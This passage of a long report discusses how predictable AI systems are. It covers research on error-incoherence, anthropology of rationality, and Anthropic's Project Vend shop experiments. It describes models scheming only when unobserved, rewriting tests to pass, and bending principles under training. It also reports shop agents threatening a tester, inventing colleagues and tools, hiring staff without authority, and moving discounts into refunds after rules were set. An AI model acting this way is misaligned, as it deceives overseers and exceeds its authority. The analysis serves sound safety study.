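|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 runs out of 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 1 run out of 10 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

The two models vary equally from run to run, but the better one scores nine times as high on incoherence. If models improve evenly across tasks, the measure will therefore tend to rise even when they become no more erratic. This is a serious problem for comparisons between small and large models. It cannot easily explain the finding about long reasoning, because models were generally less accurate on the questions they reasoned about longest, and lower accuracy by itself would tend to lower the measure.

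RobertM also objects that the paper's abstract emphasises the settings in which larger models were less consistent, although in most experiments consistency stayed the same or improved with size. For Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of MMLU questions and rose slightly on the hardest group.

The last complaint is that the conclusions about superintelligence do not follow. The small models in the synthetic experiment missed the lowest point because they lacked the ability to find it, not because they were pursuing another goal. RobertM adds that a system hiding a bad goal could look incoherent but friendly while researchers were measuring it.

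In a first reply in the comments on the post, the research team agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. They also accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results imply, especially for superintelligence. In a longer reply defending the paper, they argued that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent, that the link with task length is extremely robust, and that scheming would show up as bias because the system would reliably bring about an outcome its developers did not want. They also argued that a model with little bias and more variance would be safer, since any wrong goal it pursued would probably differ from one copy or moment to the next.

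The answer about scheming works only if the system schemes during the tests. If it behaves well whenever researchers are watching, its measured bias will be close to zero even if it later schemes when the stakes are high.

The current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence" where the conference abstract had "incoherence", and the revised blog post describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. The paper still predicts that advanced AI will be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently, except when developers have trained that goal into the system by mistake. Suppose a developer rewards a coding system whenever its software passes the tests, and the system learns to rewrite the tests. A more capable system would do this more reliably, so its remaining error would be mostly bias. The experiments did not test this kind of failure, because all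 their tasks had clear, correct targets.

### Studies of newer models

Eight months after the criticism, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, reanalysed the original data. They found that in the multiple-choice tests, when a model's most common answer is correct, the formula counts all of its error on that question as variance. They made up some examples with three options and nine attempts, and scored them with the original code:

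| Right answer | First wrong answer | Second wrong answer | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 |

So a model that is right eight times out of nine seems more incoherent than one that picks evenly among the options. The score of 1 is defensible if the question is only whether the model keeps making the same mistake, because it doesn't, but the score is misleading as a description of how erratic the model is.

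Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, including how often two attempts at a question disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. All four fell from the smallest to the largest model in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, and the same happened on GPQA. Larger models therefore gave inconsistent answers less often, even where variance made up a larger share of their error.

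They also ran a new test on 16 chat models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. They asked each model each of 175 short questions 20 times, and another language model grouped the answers into positions that one speaker couldn't sincerely hold at the same time. The questions had clear or high-stakes answers, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers, so that neither ambiguity nor indifference would explain a contradiction. A model that split evenly between two positions would score 2, and the chat models averaged about 1.06.

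Versions of GPT-4.1 with extra training on one narrow habit did much worse. The version trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4 positions and gave five incompatible identities when asked who it was. Several of these retrained models contradicted themselves more than the original did, even though they were as good at school mathematics. Ordinary chat models may have scored well partly because developers train them to give settled answers to many of the questions. None of the questions involved hours of work.

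Results on longer tasks are less reassuring. For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times each on customer-service problems and on general assistant tasks that require web browsing and handling files. Models that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to attempt a task, so their runs differ more.

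The measure of consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A model that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36, while one that succeeds in all five or fails in all five scores 1. A weak model can therefore look consistent by failing every time. This may explain part of the advantage of small models, but it would not explain the low scores of the best models.

In other work, errors mostly repeat. *MortarBench* (2026) tested models on mortgage applications, with two sets of documents for each question. When Gemini got the first version wrong, it was 10.7 times as likely to get the second wrong as when it got the first right. For the other models, this ratio ranged from 3.0 to 6.8, with GPT-5.5 the highest. *MortarBench* concludes that nearly all the errors come from false beliefs, but this is too strong, because a model that guessed at random on hard questions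 and always got easy ones right would also be more likely to get the second version wrong after getting the first wrong.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that reasoning can make a model's mistakes more alike. He tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, with no other changes. On a set of mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers from the larger model matched rose from 30 to 49 per cent with reasoning on. It rose in all ten comparisons, across both models and five sets of questions.

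This is compatible with the finding of Hägele and colleagues, who compared longer reasoning with shorter reasoning and also counted variation between right and wrong answers. Some reasoning may lead a model towards one answer, right or wrong, while unusually long reasoning may be a sign that it hasn't settled on one. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) fits this explanation. It tested two GPT-5.6 models on choices that arise in the middle of long projects, and the models reasoned longest about the kind of choice they most often got wrong. Raising reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest changed one model's accuracy by −0.2 percentage points and the other's by +2.2.

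### Errors, preferences and staying on task

Part of the dispute arises because people use "coherence" for several different properties, and a system can have one without the others. Its errors are consistent if it goes wrong in the same way each time. Its preferences are consistent if they don't conflict, as they would if it preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. It can sustain a task if it keeps working towards the same end for hours or days. A clerk who always misreads a 7 as a 1 makes consistent errors, but may still have circular preferences about holidays and give up on long jobs after a few hours.

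A model can also repeat the same answers reliably and still have answers that contradict each other. *Same Place, Different Answer* (2026) collected language models' estimates for census areas and for the smaller areas inside them, and the estimates for the smaller areas did not add up to those for the larger ones. The study then simulated models whose answers added up perfectly except for the random variation that real models show between runs. None of the simulations produced as large a mismatch as the main models' averaged answers, so averaging more runs would remove the random variation but not the contradiction.

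Longer reasoning does not seem to affect whether a model's probabilities are coherent, meaning that they agree with one another. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested this in seven leading models. For example, if a cold front has a 50 per cent chance of arriving, and rain is 80 per cent likely with it and 20 per cent likely without it, then rain must be 50 per cent likely overall. The two most coherent models reasoned the least. When a change of wording made a model reason longer about the same problem, its answers became neither more nor less coherent.

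Arguments about dangerous AI depend most on whether a system can sustain a task, which error-incoherence does not measure. Suppose a system picks a different bad goal each time it starts, then pursues it competently for a week. Its errors across many runs would be nearly all variance, even though it pursued one bad goal consistently within each run. The first reply to RobertM acknowledged that the team had not studied whether errors within a single run are correlated.

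If mistakes were independent, agents would often fail at long tasks. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of an uncorrected, fatal mistake at each step would complete a hundred steps only about 37 per cent of the time (0.99^100). *Beyond pass@1* (2026) predicts that outcomes will vary much more on long tasks than on short ones, partly because "a confused agent tends to stay confused". This is a hypothesis, but if it is right, someone who saw an agent go wrong early could predict a good deal about the rest of that run, though very little about the next one.

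## Studies of human societies, and how an AI system's position differs

A mind can have consistent preferences and stick to a plan for weeks, yet want something that nobody else can see the point of. People judge whether an aim is sensible by asking whether a person might want it, and rarely by checking it for consistency. They know what people might want because they grew up among them. Philosophers, anthropologists and economists have tried to find out how much this sense of what is reasonable varies between societies, and how much of it two minds must share to understand each other at all.

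### Wants that make sense to other people

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who says he wants a saucer of mud. When asked what for, he says he has no purpose in mind and just wants it. A patient listener would look for what attracts him to the mud. Perhaps it is a symbol, or he finds it delightful, or he would like something to call his own. If the man rejects every suggestion, Anscombe thought, his words no longer make sense.

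Anscombe's rule is that people want things "under the aspect of some good". The man may be wrong about whether the mud has the quality he sees in it, but, as *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) notes, Anscombe insists that the quality itself must really be a form of good. If he believes that mud cures warts, his want makes sense even though the belief is false, because healthy skin is worth having. If he says only that mud is brown, he hasn't explained why he wants it.

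On this view, a completely senseless final goal is impossible, because nothing counts as a want unless there is something desirable about its object. Lenman (2005), in *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah*, argues that Anscombe fails to distinguish between not knowing what someone wants and knowing what they want but not why.

Someone who says "I want a fish" wants to eat one if he is in a restaurant, and to catch one if he is on a river bank with a rod. Listeners can tell which he means because they know what people usually do with fish. They know of no usual use for a saucer of mud, so they wouldn't understand a man who said only "I want a saucer of mud." If he said he wanted someone to bring him one and place it in his hands, they would know what would satisfy him, though they would also think him odd.

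Lenman's distinction matters for forecasting because anyone who can state a paperclip maximiser's goal in full can start working out what it will do, without seeing any point in paperclips. A shared way of life helps earlier, when an observer must guess the whole goal from a few words or actions. That guess is much less reliable when the mind is unfamiliar.

Lenman also argues that reasons come from many stable desires that support one another. He is replying to the philosopher Warren Quinn, who described a man with an urge to turn on every radio he sees, though he has no wish to hear anything. Quinn thought this showed that a desire by itself gives nobody a reason to act. Most people who turn on a radio, by contrast, like music, expect to regret a life without pleasure, and know that others avoid joyless company. A creature whose only desire was to go on eating plankton would probably never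 form the idea of a reason. A paperclip maximiser could presumably learn the idea by studying people, but would have little use for it in its own decisions.

Other people's reactions may also limit which desires make sense. Yao (2019), in *The Undesirable & the Adesirable*, suggests that a desire makes sense when others can respond to it with attitudes such as resentment or gratitude. She takes this to restrict what humans can desire, though she denies that they always desire what seems good to them. This restriction need not apply to a mind that has never had such reactions or been the target of them.

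### The Azande and their oracles

Anthropologists meet whole communities whose beliefs and aims seem senseless to an outsider. The best-known case is the Azande, a farming people of central Africa. The British anthropologist Edward Evans-Pritchard lived among them on and off in southern Sudan between 1926 and 1930. According to Wheater's *Module 4 author contribution*, Evans-Pritchard wanted to challenge the belief that "primitive" and "civilized" people are fundamentally different.

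The Azande blamed witches for their misfortunes, but they also understood ordinary causes. If a granary collapsed on people resting in its shade, the Azande knew that termites had eaten through the posts. Witchcraft explained why it fell when those particular people were underneath. To find out who was responsible, they gave poison to a chicken while asking the oracle a question, and took the bird's death or survival as the answer. They then tested a second bird with the meanings of the two outcomes reversed. Evans-Pritchard ran his own household by this method and reported that it worked as well as any other he knew.

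When an oracle turned out to be wrong, the Azande agreed that the error needed explaining. *Understanding in Philosophical Anthropology* (1970) quotes Evans-Pritchard's observation that they explained it with some other mystical idea, such as interference by witchcraft or a broken taboo. Each failure of one belief therefore seemed to confirm another.

Evans-Pritchard also found an apparent contradiction in Zande beliefs about witchcraft. The Azande held that witches carry a substance in their bellies, that a post-mortem can reveal it, and that it passes down the male line. Since a Zande clan consists of people related through the male line, one positive post-mortem should show that the whole clan are witches. The Azande understood this argument but did not accept its conclusion. Evans-Pritchard thought that they had no theoretical interest in the matter and that nothing in daily life forced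 them to confront it.

According to Overing's *Introduction*, he concluded that Zande beliefs were logical but mistaken. In 1964 the philosopher Peter Winch objected to calling them mistaken, because he held that standards of rationality belong to a way of life. In his view, what people count as real, or as a contradiction, depends on what they are doing when they use those words, and the Azande were not doing science. A European who presses their ideas until they contradict each other has misunderstood them. Winch suggested that Zande rites express an acceptance that life is at the mercy of chance, and that they help neighbours deal with resentment and carry on living together.

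Winch accepted that people must be able to check their ideas against something independent of them, and that we could not grasp a form of reasoning that did not require consistency. But he claimed that only a study of the way of life can show what counts as consistent. The difficulty is that the Azande asked their oracles factual questions and felt obliged to explain the wrong answers. They would not have needed to do this if consulting an oracle had only expressed an attitude.

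Lukes (1967), in *Some problems about rationality*, replied that some standards must be common to every society whose language an outsider can learn:

1. An outsider learning the language has to be able to agree with its speakers about when someone has correctly picked out an object. Both sides therefore need a distinction between true and false.
2. Every society predicts events, and could hardly survive if it did not. Prediction makes sense only if there is a world that does not depend on what anyone says about it. Lukes credits this point to another philosopher, Martin Hollis.
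3. Speakers who could not see that a statement rules out its own denial could not tell one another anything, or reason from one truth to the next.

Hollis used similar arguments to show that translation needs a "bridgehead" of simple beliefs that translator and speaker share. Without one, a translator could not tell a strange belief from a bad translation.

On Lukes's account, all societies share logic and truth, but much of what makes an aim seem sensible is local. Lukes thought a society could supply its own standards for what makes a good reason, and even for whether a person's ends are adequate. Reasons for counting a statement as true can also be local. The Nuer, whom Evans-Pritchard also studied, say that a twin is a bird. They are connecting both twins and birds with Spirit, not claiming that twins have feathers, and someone has to learn about Nuer religion to find out why they count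 the statement as true.

This leaves open whether every possible mind shares our logic. Lukes would say that if one did not, nobody would have grounds for crediting it with beliefs. That helps little with forecasting, since a machine could act on the world whether or not anyone credited it with beliefs. Language models are an easier case because they hold conversations and translate between human languages, so much of what they write must respect the distinctions Lukes describes. But his arguments do not show what such a system would aim at.

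### The principle of charity

Donald Davidson turned the need for shared standards into a method. Suppose an explorer hears someone shout the same unknown word whenever a rabbit runs past. The explorer cannot tell what the word means without knowing what the speaker believes, and cannot discover those beliefs without understanding the speaker's words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, the solution is to assume that the speaker's beliefs mostly fit together and that, in simple cases, they are true and are about whatever caused them. "Rabbit" is then a sensible first guess, which the explorer can test against what the speaker says next.

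This assumption is the principle of charity. The explorer may have to give up any particular guess, but Davidson held that nobody can interpret anyone without the principle. He accepted that several interpretations may fit everything a speaker says and does, and compared them to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. The comparison fits wants less well, because two explanations of Ann's tea drinking can disagree about whether she likes tea.

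The anthropologist and philosopher Ernest Gellner complained that unlimited charity in interpretation rules out absurd beliefs in advance. An interpreter who keeps reinterpreting until every belief makes sense will report that no society believes anything absurd, whatever its members think. Anyone who reads a language model's answers generously and explains away each contradiction risks making the same mistake.

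Charity can also mislead when the interpreter supplies the wrong premises. In late 1778 Captain James Cook reached Hawaii during a festival that marked the yearly return of the god Lono. Priests were carrying Lono's image clockwise around the island, and Cook happened to sail around it in the same direction. The Hawaiians wrapped him in cloth, held out his arms and fed him a pig, as their rites required. After he left, a mast failed and he had to return out of season. The islanders were now hostile and stole a boat. When Cook went ashore to take their king hostage, a crowd killed him.

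*Different cultures, different rationalities?* (Lukes, 2000) examines a long quarrel over whether the Hawaiians took Captain Cook for their god Lono. Gananath Obeyesekere argued that people everywhere share a practical rationality, and that the Hawaiians could surely tell a British captain from a god. He thought they had installed Cook as a chief and killed him because feeding two ships' crews had used up their food. Marshall Sahlins answered that the Hawaiians identified Cook with Lono in their testimony, ritual and myth, and that different cultures have different rationalities.

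Lukes prefers Sahlins's way of interpreting the evidence but rejects his conclusion about rationality, because people in every culture try to form true beliefs about the world. These two positions are compatible. Someone who believes that gods can take human form, and that Lono returns from across the sea at this season and travels clockwise round the island, can reasonably suspect that a visitor who does the same is Lono. A forecaster who assumed that the Hawaiians were sensible but held British beliefs would have expected a different welcome.

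### The ultimatum game in fifteen societies

Experiments can measure such differences more directly. In the ultimatum game, one player (the proposer) receives a sum of money and offers part of it to another (the responder). If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed; otherwise, neither gets anything. They play once, and neither learns who the other is.

University students in rich countries typically offer 40 to 50 per cent of the money, and they often refuse offers below 20 per cent. If both players cared only about money, and knew this about each other, the proposer would offer as little as possible, because the responder would gain by accepting any offer above zero.

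The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and a team of anthropologists and economists took the game to fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers in twelve countries. The stakes were usually worth a day's wages or more. In 2001 they reported that average offers ranged from 26 per cent among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 per cent in Lamalera, a whaling village in Indonesia. No society played as the money-only prediction requires. Refusals varied a great deal too, as these five societies show:

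| Society | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Tsimané (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 51% | 0 of 51 |

The Tsimané and the Gnau made almost the same average offer, yet Gnau responders refused two offers in five and Tsimané responders refused none. Some Au and Gnau players turned down offers of more than half the money. Among the Au and the Gnau, accepting a gift creates a debt that the giver can call in later, and it lowers the receiver's standing until then. Responders may therefore see a large offer from an unknown person as a burden.

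A generous offer can be purely selfish if responders are likely to refuse a low one. Suppose responders offered a share of 100 coins always accept 50 but refuse 20 half the time. A proposer who offers 50 keeps 50, while one who offers 20 keeps an average of 0.5 × 80 = 40. Unless the Aché badly misjudged their neighbours, this cannot explain why they offered about half, since nobody refused any offer.

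To explain the differences, the team ranked the societies on how much people gain by working with non-relatives and on how much they buy and sell in markets. Average offers were larger in societies that ranked higher on either measure, and the two rankings together accounted for about 68 per cent of the variation in average offers between societies. Machiguenga families mostly work on their own, whereas a Lamalera whaling crew depends on many non-relatives and follows detailed rules for dividing the catch. The players' own age, sex and wealth predicted very little.

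The 68 per cent figure is rough because there were few societies and the researchers did the ranking themselves. In a second project, published in 2010, Henrich and colleagues measured market involvement by the share of its food that a household buys, and again found larger offers where people bought more of their food. Neither project shows that trade makes people fairer, since fair-minded people may find it easier to trade.

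Players often seem to have treated an unfamiliar game as something they already knew. The Orma, herders in Kenya, played a game in which each person decides how much to put into a shared fund. They named it after *harambee*, the local custom of collecting money for a school or a road, and contributed generously.

Someone who refuses money because they would rather have nothing than owe a debt can still have transitive preferences and maximise expected utility. The results therefore count against the idea that rational people are selfish, but they do not show that the players were irrational. A forecaster who knew only that the players were intelligent and consistent could have predicted little about their choices. Predicting a refusal by the Gnau required knowing what a gift means in their society.

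### How a language model learns what people find sensible

A child learns one or two ways of life from the inside, while a language model learns from the writing of people with many different ways of life. It can explain why a Zande oracle might fail and why a Gnau player might refuse a gift, and few people can do both. This makes its behavior easier to predict in ordinary cases, because a system that knows what people expect can usually meet those expectations when its instructions leave something out, such as how much wine to buy for a dinner for four.

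A model trained on descriptions of many standards does not necessarily hold any one of them. Somebody who grew up among the Gnau will probably bring Gnau ideas about gifts to a new situation, but the ideas a model applies may depend on the language of the request, the role its user assigns it, or the preferences of the people who trained it. Predicting its answer therefore requires knowing more than the range of norms in its training data.

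Developers then correct the model by training. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes two approaches in *An Alien Mind*. In one, an evaluator, usually another AI, scores the model's actions against written principles, and training rewards the actions that score higher. Pachocki thinks this works well on average but depends on which situations the training happens to cover. The other approach builds on the good behaviour in the texts a model has already learned from. But later training on very hard objectives can teach the model to bend its principles until they permit whatever achieves the goal.

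Developers can record a model's training, repeat it and change one part at a time, which gives forecasters one advantage they don't have with a child's upbringing. But children are corrected over many years by people who have to live with them, mostly in the kinds of situation they will face as adults, whereas a model may go straight from scored exercises to work that resembles none of them.

In *Human Values Are Contingent*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares argue that upbringing works on children only because of the brains they already have. They suggest that our ancestors needed to predict one another and found a shortcut in using their own brains as a model of other people's. This imitation also affects our own feelings, so we wince when someone else drops a rock on a toe. An AI has no human body or brain to start from, so it has to learn about people from scratch, as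 something unlike itself.

Human values also depend on accidents of cultural history. Yudkowsky and Soares think that the Christian belief in the equality of souls played a part in ending most slavery, and they doubt that every path through history would have led people to the same ideals. A different species would have reacted differently to each event. They conclude that raising an AI like a child would not be enough to give it human values.

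Their story about wincing is a guess, as they acknowledge. It also weakens Railton's case for a fundamental connection between learning about the world and learning what matters ethically, because a language model can learn what people want by predicting what they write, without having to trust anyone. But Heylighen may be right that models pick up people's values from the same writing. We cannot tell from arguments about evolution how strong those values are or how well they survive later training.

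### Whether such minds are alien

Pachocki calls advanced AI an alien mind because of how it is made. Developers repeat a simple adjustment an enormous number of times, which produces a system that nobody fully understands. He argues that because this process is so different from the one that produced people, we cannot assume the system will follow human principles or extend them to new cases as a person would.

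This is a good reason not to assume that the minds are similar. It is weaker evidence that they are dissimilar, because different processes can produce similar results and the model was trained on human writing. One of the failures Pachocki describes, reasoning towards a convenient conclusion, is also common in people. It gives a forecaster reason to distrust a model's stated principles, but for much the same reason that they might distrust a politician's.

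*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes several meanings of "alien". A system may have an unfamiliar mix of abilities, goals that people did not intend, or ideas that nobody would have thought of. People could still describe all of these. The paper also proposes a stronger possibility, that a model may use distinctions for which there is no adequate human concept. It compares this to the ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, which scientists study for generations without working out what its activity means.

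Part of their case is mathematical. Each property of a model's internal states corresponds to a set of those states, and a system with n possible states has 2^n such sets. A system with only 100 states has about 10^30 sets, far more than anyone could describe. In the idealised version, with infinitely many states, there are more possible properties than finite descriptions in any language.

The same count applies to a human brain, however, and most of these sets are arbitrary collections that no system would ever use. Pierucci and colleagues accept that experiments have to show whether trained models use any distinction that people cannot express. In the experiments they outline, researchers could locate a pattern of activity, change it, and record how the model's behaviour changes, without being able to say what the pattern represents.

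Engineers could use such a pattern for prediction without understanding it. If one always became active shortly before a model abandoned a task, it could serve as an alarm, much as sailors used a falling barometer before anyone had a good theory of storms. The greater danger is that some patterns go unnoticed because most current methods start from a human concept, such as deception, and search for its counterpart in the model.

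Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, think people should stop calling language models an alien intelligence until someone says what the phrase means. They trace this way of talking to earlier uses of machine learning in science, and before that to an old philosophical hope for knowledge free from the human point of view. Such talk had some use in science. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, may rely on features too complex for people to grasp, but scientists can still check whether its predictions are correct.

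No such agreed test exists for intelligence in conversation. Millière and Buckner object that using the label means attributing intelligence to a system from its behaviour alone, without having to find out how it produces that behaviour. A student who has memorised the answers and one who understands the subject may hand in identical papers, but they will do very differently on a new question.

In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds on stories that test whether someone can recognise another person's false belief. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to the stories that should not have mattered, and the model did much worse. When a child passes such a test, psychologists can infer a good deal about how she will treat people, because they know how the ability normally develops. They have no such knowledge about machines, and this is still true of newer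 models, although those are far more capable.

The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Pachocki warns against inferring from a machine's humanlike behavior that it is humanlike underneath, as do Millière and Buckner. Calling the machine "alien" adds little to this warning, and it could lead people to neglect what they can predict, including much that a model has absorbed from human texts. Some researchers go further, holding that training gives a model a humanlike character, which ordinary psychology can largely describe.

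### Copies, reputation, bodies and surroundings

A company can run many copies of the same AI model at once. If the copies have the same instructions, tests on a few of them predict the behavior of the rest much better than tests on a few people predict the behavior of a population. But the copies also share weaknesses. Human institutions depend on differences between people, as when a patient asks for a second opinion. If one copy misreads an unusual scan, a copy that checks its work may well misread it too, so a mistake that only one doctor might have made can occur in every hospital that uses the system.

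Reputation makes people easier to predict because they have something to lose. A shopkeeper who cheats will soon run out of customers, so the neighbours can expect him to be honest. A copy of a language model usually has no such reputation to protect, because the next user meets a copy with no record of the conversation, although some products now keep memories. The model may still behave well because it learned from the writing of people who cared what others thought. Players in the ultimatum game also followed their society's customs when playing anonymously, but their communities had taught them those customs and would keep enforcing them after the game. With a model, enforcement falls mostly to the developer, who has a reputation to protect but may hear of a problem only after many copies have repeated it.

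An AI system has no body, so some of the safest predictions about living creatures, such as that they will look for food, do not apply to it. *Against Coercion* suggests that human neurophysiology probably determines much of what people notice and which goals they pursue, so a mind without it may find different things important. A model also does not become careless from hunger or poor sleep. Its lapses have other causes, such as the wording of a request, and people have far less experience of recognising them.

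Surroundings matter for an agent's skill as well as its aims. In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, and argue that it never belongs to an agent alone. They compare it to the power to light a bulb, which a battery, a wire and a socket have together but not separately. Similarly, they say, a person can do what we call intelligent only together with tools, language, institutions and other people. They infer that one cannot compare the intelligence of different agents on a single scale, which is the purpose of Legg and Hutter's measure.

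This is partly a matter of definition. A good planner takes many skills from one job to the next, just as a battery still produces current in another circuit. But Barack and Jaegle are right that performance often does not survive a change of setting, and the same is true of reasonable behaviour. An employee's conduct stays sensible in large part because colleagues show disapproval and managers ask questions. An AI system may likewise look sensible in a test partly because the testers gave clear instructions and stepped in when something went wrong.

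An AI system's surroundings increasingly include other AI systems. Millière and Buckner describe a 2023 experiment by Park and colleagues in which language models ran 25 characters in a simulated town. The characters passed on news, formed relationships and organised a Valentine's Day party, although the researchers had given them only short initial descriptions. Their customs were recognisably human, as you would expect from systems that learned from human writing.

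Such customs may not stay human if the systems keep dealing mainly with one another, since a habit that suits them may spread without any person there to find it strange. Testing a model together with the people, tools and other systems it will work with should therefore give better forecasts than testing it alone. Even those forecasts may soon be out of date because, as Pachocki notes, the systems a model deals with are also changing very quickly.

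## How AI systems have behaved in use, and whether people foresaw it

In the spring of 2025, the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in a San Francisco office for about a month under the name Claudius. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the experiment, which the company set up with Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems by giving them businesses to manage. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claudius was instructed to make a profit by stocking popular products, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

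Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and used the messaging service Slack to deal with customers, who were Anthropic employees. It could search the web, and it kept notes because the shop's full history was too long to process at once. Andon Labs restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and also posed as the wholesalers without telling Claudius.

Some of its work was good. It quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products when a customer wanted a Dutch chocolate milk, and it refused to explain how to make harmful substances. Other decisions would have baffled a human shopkeeper:

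- A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind.
- One employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others then wanted metal cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost, and sold them at a loss.
- It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and carried on after a customer pointed this out.
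- It gave Anthropic employees 25 per cent off, although they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them questioned this, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes. It was offering them again within days.

On 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the family in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it had no body, it sent a series of alarmed emails to the security team. Then it noticed that it was April Fool's Day. It recorded a meeting that never took place, in which security told it that someone had made it believe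 it was human as a joke. It then went back to work. Anthropic does not know what set this off or why it stopped.

The shop lost money.

### What Claudius lacked

A shopkeeper who behaves like this may lack skill, may not understand what people expect of a shopkeeper, or may want something other than profit. Each explanation fits most of what Claudius did:

| What Claudius did | Lack of skill | Lack of social knowledge | A different aim |
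|---|---|---|---|
| Let the $100 offer pass | It did not check the price, or lost track of the offer | It did not see that the customer was serious and wanted a yes or no | It cared more about giving a polite reply than about the sale |
| Sold metal cubes below cost | It did not find out the cost | It took an office joke for ordinary demand | It wanted to please whoever was asking |
| Brought back the discounts | It forgot its own decision | It did not realise that customers were haggling for fun | It wanted to please whoever was asking |

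Choosing between the columns requires changing one thing and leaving the rest alone. For example, if Claudius stops selling at a loss once it can see what each item cost, it probably lacked information, but if it continues, a different aim becomes more likely.

Anthropic and Andon Labs changed many things at once in the second phase, so it was not such an experiment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5) took over the shop. The stock system now always displayed the purchase price, and Claudius got customer-records software, a web browser, reminders, and instructions to research prices and delivery times before quoting any. Weeks with losses became rare, and the business opened in New York and London. But customers had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts, so nobody can tell how much of the recovery came from Claudius running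 the shop better. Anthropic counts the required research among the most effective changes, which suggests that Claudius could have found sensible prices earlier but had not looked for them.

Claudius's behaviour after it was given a manager is better evidence about its aims. The manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash, was introduced partly to stop Claudius giving things away. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and Seymour approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. Much of the generosity had moved to a form that the new rules did not cover, as one would expect of an agent with a standing tendency to please people. If Claudius had merely failed to see that discounts cost money, its generosity should have shrunk. Seymour ran on the same underlying model and had the same tendency. Anthropic suspects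 that many of the problems arose because the models were trained to be helpful, and so did business like a friend who wants to be nice.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven such machines in the offices of AI and technology companies. At one of them, a model announced a happy hour at which everything cost a dollar, and agreed to a customer's request for a Tesla Cybertruck. It took in $40 for goods that would have cost about $493,000. Andon Labs remarks that no human would make this mistake. Yet when someone asked whether the happy hour was financially viable, the model worked out the figures itself and asked for permission to cancel orders. It could do the arithmetic all along but did not do it until prompted, much as most people can solve the puzzle about Jack, Anne and George once "cannot be determined" is no longer an option.

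The same model had been adding scores for trust and business to every message because a customer had asked it to, and it seemed to give these scores more weight than profit. So part of the trouble was a different aim, which a customer had supplied a few days or hours earlier. Even a forecaster who knew the model's training and instructions would not have predicted that aim.

Some failures in the second phase look more like ignorance. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, and both agents supported the idea until someone told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts for onions. Plenty of human shopkeepers would not know this either. When another report of trouble came in, this time about shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the employee who reported it as a security guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It also had no authority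 to hire anyone. A model that has read so much could almost certainly have stated the minimum wage if asked, so a test of its social knowledge would not have revealed its failure to apply it.

Asking a model what it was doing is of limited help in identifying deception. Andon Labs found deception hard to tell from hallucination and forgetting, since all three produce confident false statements. One agent, running on GPT-5, described a nonexistent tool for filling Amazon shopping carts, and supplied the tool's name and settings when an employee doubted it. In another case, a small open model invented a pricing team, and an Andon Labs employee asked for the members' names. The model wrote in its reasoning that it had no actual names and would choose some generic ones, then presented four imaginary people as its colleagues. An observer could rule out honest confusion only because of this written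 reasoning.

### When newer models became ruthless

Claudius, an AI shopkeeper, was too kind in 2025. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes how Wall Street Journal reporters took over a machine and talked it into giving away its entire stock. Models in Andon Labs' simulations soon had the opposite fault, though someone who had watched Claudius might have predicted that AI shopkeepers would stay too kind.

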